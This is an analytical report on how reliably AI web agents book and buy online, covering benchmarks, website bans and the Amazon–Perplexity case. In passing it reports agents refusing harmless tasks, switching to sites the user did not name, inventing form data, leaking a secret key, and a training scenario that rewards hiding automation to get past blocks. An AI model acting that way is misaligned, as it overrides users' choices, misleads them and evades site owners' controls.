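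## How reliably do current agents complete real web tasks?

OpenAI released Operator, one of the first web agents for the general public, in January 2025. OpenAI said it used reinforcement learning to train the model behind Operator to reason about what was on the screen. Operator paused for the user's approval before important actions, such as placing an order, and gave the user control of the browser to enter passwords and card details. OpenAI reported that the model completed 38.1 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of short desktop tasks. Google, Anthropic and the start-up Manus released similar agents around the same time.

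In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for a model released in autumn 2026, OpenAI credits progress in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. Astra fills in routine gaps in a request but waits for the user's answer on consequential decisions. Automatic safety checks can also pause a task in ChatGPT until the user reviews the next action.

OpenAI tested Astra on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. It scored 2.4 percent (lower is better), compared with 22.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 11.5 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, without the approvals and automatic reviews that its products normally use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) similarly claims that the model, released on 22 September, is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse.

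There appear to be no published figures on what share of bookings any of these products completed correctly, and no independent trial in which agents bought real tickets.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tested five commercial browser agents through their ordinary interfaces on 198 tasks in November and December 2025. A typical task involved three websites, such as comparing laptops across several shops. Manus did best, meeting every requirement on 8.0 percent of tasks. Perplexity's Comet met every requirement on only 6.0 percent, although it earned 48.0 percent in partial credit. Google Flights was one of the two hardest websites, and choosing a range of dates was one of the hardest actions.

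These low scores partly reflect strict marking. Graduate students given an hour for each task fully completed only 10.0 percent, usually failing because they overlooked one requirement. Xu and colleagues also left out purchases, as well as websites that require a login or block automated visitors. Their results suggest that agents in late 2025 had trouble with fare searches, but do not measure how often those agents would have bought the wrong ticket.

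### Everyday transactions on live sites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real transactions, with 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. A person first completed each task while software recorded the network traffic, then identified the request that would have placed the order or submitted the form. When an agent later sent the same request, the software saved a copy and blocked it. The agent therefore had to deal with the real website up to the last click, but no order or form went through.

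The researchers excluded tasks that required a phone code, an identity document, or a payment they couldn't safely block. Eight models each attempted every task once, with the same agent software and a 30-minute time limit. The results date from April 2026.

| Model | All 153 tasks | 13 travel tasks | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 23.1% | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 30.8% | $1.02 |
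| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 0% | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 30.8% | $1.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 7.7% | $1.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 15.4% | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 7.7% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 0% | $0.11 |

The best travel score, 30.8 percent, is 4 successes out of 13, so one task changes it by 7.7 points. With so few tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percent. The paper's more detailed breakdown lists two travel successes for Gemini 3 Flash instead of four, and two for Sonnet 4.6 instead of three. Zhang and colleagues treat the figures in the table above as authoritative, but neither set of figures is enough to rank the models on travel.

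Overall, 68 of the 153 tasks were not completed by any of the eight models, and no task was completed by all eight. People took a median of about four and a half minutes per task, and Sonnet 4.6 took about ten. These results came out a month before the date by which Douglas had agreed that flight booking would be "totally solved". They count against that forecast, but not decisively, because the comparison left out Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model at the time.

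The scores may also overstate how many transactions would have gone through. The eight models made 1,224 attempts, and the percentages in the table imply that 215 passed. But the software intercepted a final request in only 111 attempts, so at least 104 of the passes, nearly half, came from attempts in which the agent never sent the request that would have completed the task. The rules allow this if the agent finished all the earlier steps and something then blocked it at an accepted stopping point. This is a fair way to measure skill, even though the transaction would not have been completed.

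By May 2026, ClawBench's leaderboard had adopted a stricter rule, which counts an attempt as a success only if the software intercepts the final request and a judge model then approves its contents. Under this rule, the eight models' average success rate on the April attempts would be at most 9.1 percent, compared with 17.6 percent under the original rule.

### Blocked, unwilling or unable?

An agent may fail a task for reasons that have little to do with how well it can use a website. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and assigned one or more causes to each.

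| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Defences against bots | 8 |
| Stopped before the final request | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Caught in a loop of repeated actions | 3 |
| Invented information for a form | 2 |

If the sample is typical, bot defences affected about 31 of Sonnet 4.6's 102 failures. Even if all of those attempts had succeeded without the defences, the model's success rate would have been about 54 percent. This estimate is rough because it depends on eight cases, but it suggests that bot defences explain only part of the model's unreliability.

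Some agents responded badly to being blocked, switching to a website the task hadn't named. GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on Zillow, a property website, which asked it to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. After failing this check several times, the agent went to another property website, but didn't apply for a flat there either. Other agents ordered through DoorDash when the task specified Uber Eats. A traveller might welcome a switch to another travel site, but not if they had chosen a particular airline for its refund rules or because they had a voucher.

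The cases of stopping early are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe them as hesitation before committing to a transaction. In their main example, Sonnet 4.6 put a cleanser and a serum in a shopping basket and began entering the delivery address at checkout. The recording ends in the middle of the street name, after less than three minutes. Because the agent was still typing, it doesn't seem to have been hesitating, and a software fault seems at least as likely.

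Other failures were clearly due to a lack of skill. One task was to create a poll on Doodle, a scheduling website, with four possible meeting times. Qwen 3.5 switched the calendar to the month view because moving one week at a time would be slow, and it finished in about four and a half minutes. Gemini 3 Flash sent the same kind of invalid command more than a hundred times until it ran out of time.

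GPT-5.4's score of 6.5 percent is probably a poor measure of its skill. Its median attempt had four tool calls, and in at least half of its attempts it sent no network requests, so it can't have loaded a page. In 85 of the 153 attempts, the agent simply exited. Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds, but their categories for how attempts ended don't separate refusals from software faults. Developers need to know the cause, because more practice with calendars wouldn't stop a model from refusing to open an airline's website.

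ClawBench also started each attempt with a new browser profile and had nobody to solve a CAPTCHA or log in, both of which Operator's users could do. A user willing to step in may need only a minute to get a blocked agent moving again, so ClawBench probably understates how useful a supervised agent can be.

### Sonnet as its own judge

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also judged every attempt, including its own. To check for bias, people reviewed all 153 attempts by Sonnet 4.6 and all 153 by GPT-5.4.

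| Agent | Passed by the judge | Passed by people | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 53 | 143 of 153 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 13 | 130 of 153 |

The judge was slightly stricter with Sonnet 4.6 than human reviewers were. These totals imply that 47 attempts passed both reviews, so the human reviewers agreed with most of the judge's individual verdicts. The 33.3 percent score doesn't seem to result from bias in the model's favour.

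The judge and people agreed on 85 percent of GPT-5.4's attempts, but only on ones that both marked as failures. The judge passed 10 attempts, people passed 13, and they disagreed about 23, so they passed none of the same attempts. Either the judge couldn't recognize this model's successes or the researchers mismatched some of the records. GPT-5.4's success rate is low by both counts, but the judge's verdicts on individual attempts would be useless as a reward for training.

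Some of the judge's reasoning is also doubtful. In one task, Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and a 20-piece box of McNuggets. The judge objected when it added a 20-piece item to the basket, apparently because the person who recorded the reference solution had ordered two 10-piece boxes. The attempt still deserved to fail, because the agent's final request lacked a required field and would not have placed an order. In another case, the judge passed an agent that had filled in a charity's form with an invented phone number.

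### Long tasks across several sites

Many errands involve more than one website. The Odysseys test, which Jang and colleagues published in April 2026, has 200 such tasks on the live web. Some combine errands from people's real browsing histories, and researchers or a language model wrote the others. One task is to plan a trip to Japan for a Canadian living in the United States. The agent has to find out how to renew the passport, check visa rules and travel warnings, and compare insurance from two companies. The average request is 272 words.

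| Model | Every requirement met | Average share of requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 13.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 38.4% |

Opus 4.6 took about 81 steps per task on average, several times as many as a flight booking needs.

GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Sonnet 4.6 on Odysseys but completed only a fifth as many tasks on ClawBench. It can evidently use websites about as well as Sonnet 4.6 when it doesn't exit early. The benchmarks also contain different kinds of tasks. Jang and colleagues screened the browsing histories for tasks that required a login, and most of their example tasks involve finding and comparing information. A model may be more willing to compare insurance policies than to buy one.

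### From two-minute tasks to two-hour tasks

The most widely quoted scores come from OSWorld, whose tasks take a person about two minutes. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 83.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 85.0 percent for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. Operator's model had scored 38.1 percent on the original test less than a year and a half earlier. The corrections make the comparison inexact, but they can't explain an improvement this large.

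*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), also from June, introduced a much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. To submit an expenses claim in one task, the agent must follow a written guide, match receipts against bank records, find an employee's details in an old report and notice an email that arrives partway through and changes the claim. Copies of 31 websites provide services such as email and banking, so bot defences don't affect the results.

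| Model, with several actions allowed per step | Every requirement met | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | About $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | About $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | About $26 |

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task of more than 163 minutes. Giving GPT-5.5 up to 500 steps instead of 150 made almost no difference.

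The agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and stopped without checking the result. Clicking and typing were rarely the main problem. The agents spent less than 7 percent of their effort on recovering from mistakes or repairing them. Some also did damage. One agent published a software project but included a secret access key in the files.

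These results are weak evidence of how likely an agent is to book a flight successfully, because many of the tasks are much longer and involve specialist work. More than a quarter require editing images, video, sound or 3D models. A flight booking is closer in length to the original OSWorld tasks. The failures are still relevant because an agent that misses a change during the task may pay a fare that has risen above $250.

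### Scores for newer models

All the models in these three tests have since been replaced. The following figures are from Steel's public table of OSWorld 2.0 scores as of 27 November 2026.

| Model | Who ran the test | Every requirement met | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
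| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, on tasks that work offline | Not listed | 69.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline | Not listed | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Agents have clearly improved since June, when the best model met every requirement on about a fifth of the tasks. The runs by Snorkel AI, a data company that helped create the test, are the most useful evidence because it didn't make either model. They suggest that by late 2026 a leading agent could fully complete about three in ten of these long tasks.

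Steel's table had no entries for Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in computer use, so the table may leave out some existing scores. There appear to be no published ClawBench or Odysseys results for these three models or Gemini 4. We therefore don't know how often the best current agents complete everyday transactions on live websites.

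The closest substitute is Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9 percent for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. But according to *OSWorld 2.0*, only about a third of the test's public tasks rely mainly on software with a graphical interface, so an agent can do much of the work without a browser.

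Vendors publish higher scores. In July, Raman reported in *Claude Fable 5 Is the New SOTA Browser Agent* that Fable 5 had scored 80 percent on an open-source browser test, 12 points more than GPT-5.5. Raman was writing for Anchor, which sells tools for running browser agents. The score may well be accurate, but a reader can't compare it with ClawBench without knowing how many of the tasks changed anything on a website.

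### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most of these scores measure the chance of success on one attempt. A person who uses an agent regularly needs it to succeed every time, and the single-attempt score doesn't determine how consistently it will succeed. An agent that completes 80 percent of its tasks might have an 80 percent chance on every task, or it might always succeed on four-fifths of them and always fail on the rest. The next table shows how often the agent would complete the same task five times in a row in each case.

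| Average success on one attempt | Five out of five, if all tasks are equally hard | Five out of five, if each task always succeeds or always fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 99% |

Real agents fall somewhere between the two columns. The distinction matters because users can learn to avoid a website where the agent always fails, but they can't predict a random failure on one where it usually succeeds.

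To measure repeated success, researchers have to run each task several times. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimated chance that k attempts would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Averaging this over all the tasks gives a measure called pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced with *τ-bench*. If an agent books the right flight in 6 of 8 attempts, the estimate for three successes in a row is C(6, 3) / C(8, 3) = 20/56, or about 36 percent.

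Some researchers instead report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds, as Guo and colleagues did for their trained model. Only two of the same agent's eight attempts failed, so any three must include a success. Its score for three attempts would be 100 percent by this measure, compared with 36 percent by pass^k. Counting the best of several attempts makes sense for a task like writing a program, where the user can test each version and keep one that works, but much less for booking flights, because each failed attempt may have bought a ticket.

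ClawBench gave each model only one attempt at each task, so it can't measure repeated success. Anthropic's own OSWorld 2.0 score for Claude Opus 5 is an average over five runs, which is more precise than a score from one run but doesn't show how many tasks the agent completed in all five.

It also matters whether the agent notices its failures. Suppose one agent books the right flight 90 percent of the time, reports failure 9 percent of the time and buys the wrong ticket 1 percent of the time. Another books the right flight 95 percent of the time and buys the wrong ticket the other 5 percent. Many travellers would reasonably prefer the first agent despite its lower success rate, because the second buys the wrong ticket five times as often.

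### How much of a score comes from reinforcement learning?

OSWorld scores more than doubled between Operator and the models of mid-2026, and OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train both the earliest and the latest of its own models in that period. These scores don't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, because they also reflect every other change to the model and the software around it.

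Test settings alone can change a score noticeably. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the share of tasks Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed rose from 13.9 to 18.2 percent when it could send several actions in one step. The difference is about five tasks, so some of it may be chance, and the partial score stayed at about 49 percent. With the same change, Claude Opus 4.8 gained about two points on full completion and more than five on the partial score.

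Scores also depend on the version of the test. Claude Opus 5 got a partial score of 68.3 percent in Snorkel's run and 70.6 percent in Anthropic's. Its score is 75.4 percent in a later Anthropic table, reproduced by Tabbit, that compares it with Fable 5.1. The increase is probably because Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading by then. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reported 59.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra got 47.5 percent on version 1.1 of the test. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse, so the two results probably come from different tasks or different agent software.

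Companies also choose which result to publish. Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three runs. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points between runs, the best of three will be about 1.7 points above its average. OpenAI reports the highest score that GPT-6 Astra reached at any level of reasoning effort. These choices are legitimate when the company discloses them, but they can account for part of a small lead over a competitor.

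Reinforcement learning probably contributed to these products. It improved small open models in controlled trials, and OpenAI names it among the reasons for its progress. To estimate how much it contributed, a company would have to compare the finished model with a copy from just before reinforcement learning, using the same tasks, software and settings. The difference would still include any gains from practice on mathematics and programming, which Amazon found can carry over to web tasks. To isolate the effect of practice on websites, the company would have to train another copy without that practice, which would be expensive for a model of this size.

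## Will websites let agents book and buy?

Even a skilled agent can't book a flight on a site that blocks it. Suppose an agent books correctly 95 percent of the time on sites that allow it, but four in ten sites block it. It completes 57 percent of its bookings, and perfect skill would raise that only to 60 percent.

Refusals can also distort training. If the agent gets through on only one of eight attempts, by hiding that it is automated, GRPO gives that attempt a large positive advantage, which makes the agent more likely to hide it again. To prevent this, a developer could reward the agent for reporting the refusal and stopping. The reward would have to apply only on sites that refuse agents, or the agent would learn to report refusals that never happened.

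### United's ban

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines added a clause on AI agents to its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they book. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) reproduces the wording. The clause forbids passengers from using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else from the airline. United's definition of an agent includes AI-enabled browsers and applies even if the passenger supervises or approves each action. A booking would therefore still be forbidden if the agent asked the traveller to confirm before payment, as Yang and colleagues recommend. It is less clear whether an agent may look up fares, because the definition mentions searching but the clause does not.

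Southern (2026) reports in *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* that United Airlines requires AI agents to have written permission but still lets search engines index its public pages. United also reserved the right to cancel reservations that break this rule, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*. A confirmation page would therefore be weaker evidence of success, because United could cancel the ticket after the agent had received its reward.

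Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026) quotes a statement to CBS News in which United gave security and legal reasons for the ban. The airline warned that sharing account details with an AI assistant can expose sensitive information, and that the assistant may make purchases the customer didn't intend. It also said that using an agent to check in could violate federal rules, including one requiring travellers to verify that their luggage contains no banned substances.

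The concern about unintended purchases is reasonable, because some models often confirmed harmful bookings in Zhou and colleagues' tests. The check-in rule is a weaker reason to ban bookings, because an agent could buy the ticket and leave check-in to the traveller.

Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst whom Slashdot also quotes, gave commercial reasons, saying that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary on top of Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies, and doesn't want to pay for a surge of bot searches. Cross reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, has also said the company wants to avoid a new intermediary. The ban applies only to unauthorized agents. That fits both explanations, since United could still admit agents after vetting their security or charging them for access.

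American Airlines also requires outside services to get its written permission before using its website or app. It may deny a customer access if a booking someone else makes for them breaks its terms. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, which connects airlines with travel agencies, told *Newsweek* that some airlines have begun to limit traffic from AI systems. Mills (2026) reports in *Seeking Value* that Jordan expects the limits to be temporary, but his company hopes to sell services to agencies whose customers shop through AI assistants.

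### Amazon against Perplexity

US courts have not settled how far a website can enforce such a ban. The main case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose built-in assistant can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Before Comet launched, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

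Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. A district court temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The court considered the assistant a tool, and the user's own browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. It therefore concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed the store. It also said that a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

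The court limited its ruling to this design. A court might treat an agent differently if its browser runs on the developer's servers. Training on live sites looks even harder to defend under this reasoning, because the developer runs all the browsers and no customer is involved.

The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms as a contract. Ropes & Gray cites an earlier dispute in which hiQ, which collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, won an appeal under the same hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

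Amazon is now relying on contract law too. The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case returned to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because the August ruling depended on what those servers did.

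Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The August ruling found that Perplexity probably didn't break a hacking law, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to serve every agent it detects, so it doesn't help Muse get past the block.

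### Testing the shops instead of the agents

Tests such as ClawBench compare agents on the same tasks, so a low score can reflect the websites as well as the agents. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) instead kept the task and method fixed and varied the merchant. They asked whether an agent can reach the offer, whether the published terms are enough to decide on the purchase, and whether there would later be proof of what the merchant had offered. They work for Evolutionairy AI, a company in this field.

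They approached the sites with a simple program that identified itself and its operator, with an automated browser that did the same, and with a person's ordinary browser, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step. The first two never tried to get around a barrier.

Four large merchants were fully assessed in September 2026. Each had to satisfy a request with seven conditions, including the total price, dates and refund terms.

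| Merchant | Declared agents | Person's browser | Conditions the pages settled | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Refused | Admitted | 6 of 7 | Two refund policies that seemed to conflict |
| Resort | Refused | Admitted | 6 of 7 | No statement about tax |
| Hotel | Refused | Admitted | 5 of 7 | A nightly fee shown for some dates only, and no cancellation terms before booking |
| Subscription service | Automated browser admitted | Not tested | 3 of 7 | Hardware price, shipping and tax |

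The airline's fares included taxes and charges, so an agent with a $250 limit could have checked the total there. It couldn't have checked the total at the resort, but it could have ruled the resort out, because the cancellation rule on its pages was clear and didn't meet the buyer's requirement. None of the four merchants published enough to confirm that an offer met the whole request. Before payment, the only record of any merchant's offer was the one the agent kept.

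The benchmark also scores each site in a way that shows how much evidence is missing. If L is the weighted share of checks that a site passes and C is the share that the assessors could decide, then

score = 100 × L / C, with bounds from 100 × L to 100 × (L + 1 − C)

The hotel and the subscription service both scored 50 with the declared automated browser. The assessors could decide only 15 percent of the hotel's checks, so its score could have been anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5. They could decide 90 percent of the subscription service's checks, which narrowed the range to 45 to 55.

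De Valois-Franklin and colleagues then tried the home pages of 555 sites, drawn from merchants that two payment companies name as clients. The two declared agents could both read 70.5 percent of the pages, and neither could read 18.9 percent. Among the 35 travel sites, neither agent could read 15 (43 percent). With so few sites, the true share could be anywhere from about 28 to 59 percent.

These figures don't show that sites refuse agents because they are agents. The researchers sent no undeclared requests for comparison, and some sites may have rejected any visitor from the researchers' location in Canada. A site might also admit an agent that could prove its identity, which these agents could not do. But a site may show its home page to an agent and then block it at checkout.

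The terms of another 330 merchants, nearly all retailers, were assessed automatically. The simple program could work out the full price at only 18 of them. Tax was the obstacle at 137 and shipping at 41. The true number may be higher than 18, because a later audit by an AI model gave a different result for 43 percent of the failing verdicts it checked on prices and terms.

### Booking without clicking

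Some of these problems come from making software read pages designed for people. A direct interface instead lets a program send a request with named fields and get a structured reply. Travel agencies already book this way. United Airlines (2025), for example, announced a long-term agreement to offer its products to agencies and corporate buyers through Travelport's platform.

Newer standards are meant for AI agents. The Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) standardize checkout between an agent and a business. Google's Agent Payments Protocol adds cryptographically signed records of what the user authorized.

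On a direct interface, an agent might turn "Book the cheapest nonstop flight from Boston to Chicago on 12 March, under $250" into three requests. The field names here are made up, since real systems differ.

| Request | Fields the agent fills in | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Search | from: BOS; to: ORD or MDW; date: 2027-03-12; stops: 0; passengers: 1 | A list of offers, each with a number, total price and expiry time |
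| Hold | offer: 17 | "Held until 14:20" or "Sold out" |
| Book | offer: 17; passenger; maximum total: $250; payment token; request number: 8841 | A booking record, or an error such as "Total is now $263" |

The agent makes three decisions instead of twenty or more. If each is right 95 percent of the time, it succeeds in 86 percent of attempts, compared with 36 percent for twenty clicks. That comparison overstates the interface's advantage, because one request contains several choices. If the agent instead has a 95 percent chance of getting each of the 11 fields right, it succeeds 57 percent of the time.

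The action space is still large, with about 179 million possible one-way searches across 700 airports and a year of dates. But the agent doesn't have to find a box or operate a calendar. The software can also reject an impossible date with a message that explains the mistake, though it can't catch a valid date that is wrong, such as 13 March.

Explicit replies also make it clearer whether a booking went through. On a web page, an agent that sees no change after clicking "Reserve" risks booking twice if it clicks again. If the interface treats requests with the same number as one order, the agent can safely resend its request.

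During training, a program can compute the reward by checking the booking record against the instruction, without a judge model reading screenshots. It can also compare the fare with the other offers in the search results, although that shows only that the flight was the cheapest one the interface returned. If every change has to go through the interface, a log of the requests would reveal a duplicate booking or a cancelled trip. The developer would still need a test version of the interface, because requests to the live one would buy actual tickets.

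De Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out that a merchant's signature on the record proves what the merchant committed to, but not that the purchase matched the buyer's request. A ticket for 13 March could have a valid signature even if the buyer had asked for a different date.

### What a direct interface leaves unsolved

The agent still has to turn a traveller's wishes into values for the interface's fields. In Mills's example, a request to book a trip within company policy doesn't specify whose policy applies or what it restricts. An interface might have a field for the earliest departure time, but the agent still wouldn't know from it whether the traveller would pay $7 more to avoid a 5:30 a.m. flight. The GPT-4o agent in *τ-bench* failed most of the airline tasks, even though they use function calls instead of a browser. That model is old and some of the checks were faulty, but the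 result suggests that clicking was not the only difficulty.

If the airline doesn't offer a hold, the fare can change before booking, and the agent may have to search again and ask whether a higher fare is acceptable. Jordan considers disruptions after the sale, such as delayed and rerouted flights, the hardest part of using AI to manage trips. These may require several new bookings and partial refunds, so a single confirmation record would no longer be enough to judge whether the agent succeeded.

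Using an interface also doesn't exempt an agent from a company's ban. United says in its statement that it will restrict unauthorized agents through travel agencies and aggregators as well as on its own site. An agent that books through an agency's connection may therefore face the same ban.

Few websites in the October benchmark offered an interface designed for agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found a UCP profile, a file that describes how agents can do business with the site, on 28 of the 429 sites where they could look for one, or 6.5 percent. Of those 28 sites, 24 were retailers, so at most four were travel companies. Twenty-one of the 28 referred to shops on a single commerce platform. A profile suggests that the shop, or its platform, is preparing for agents, but it doesn't show that an agent can complete a purchase. The survey counted only one of the competing standards and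 would have missed private connections such as Travelport's, so more companies may accept structured orders than these figures suggest.

Adoption has also been uneven. In March 2026, the company behind one large AI assistant scaled back purchases inside the chat window and sent buyers to merchants' own checkout pages. Travel technology companies are more optimistic. Travelport launched TripServices, a booking and servicing platform, in June 2026, and Jordan predicted that within three years travellers could stop using ordinary browsers to shop for trips. Mills reported the forecast from a video series presented by Cognizant, a Travelport supplier, and both companies would profit if it came true.
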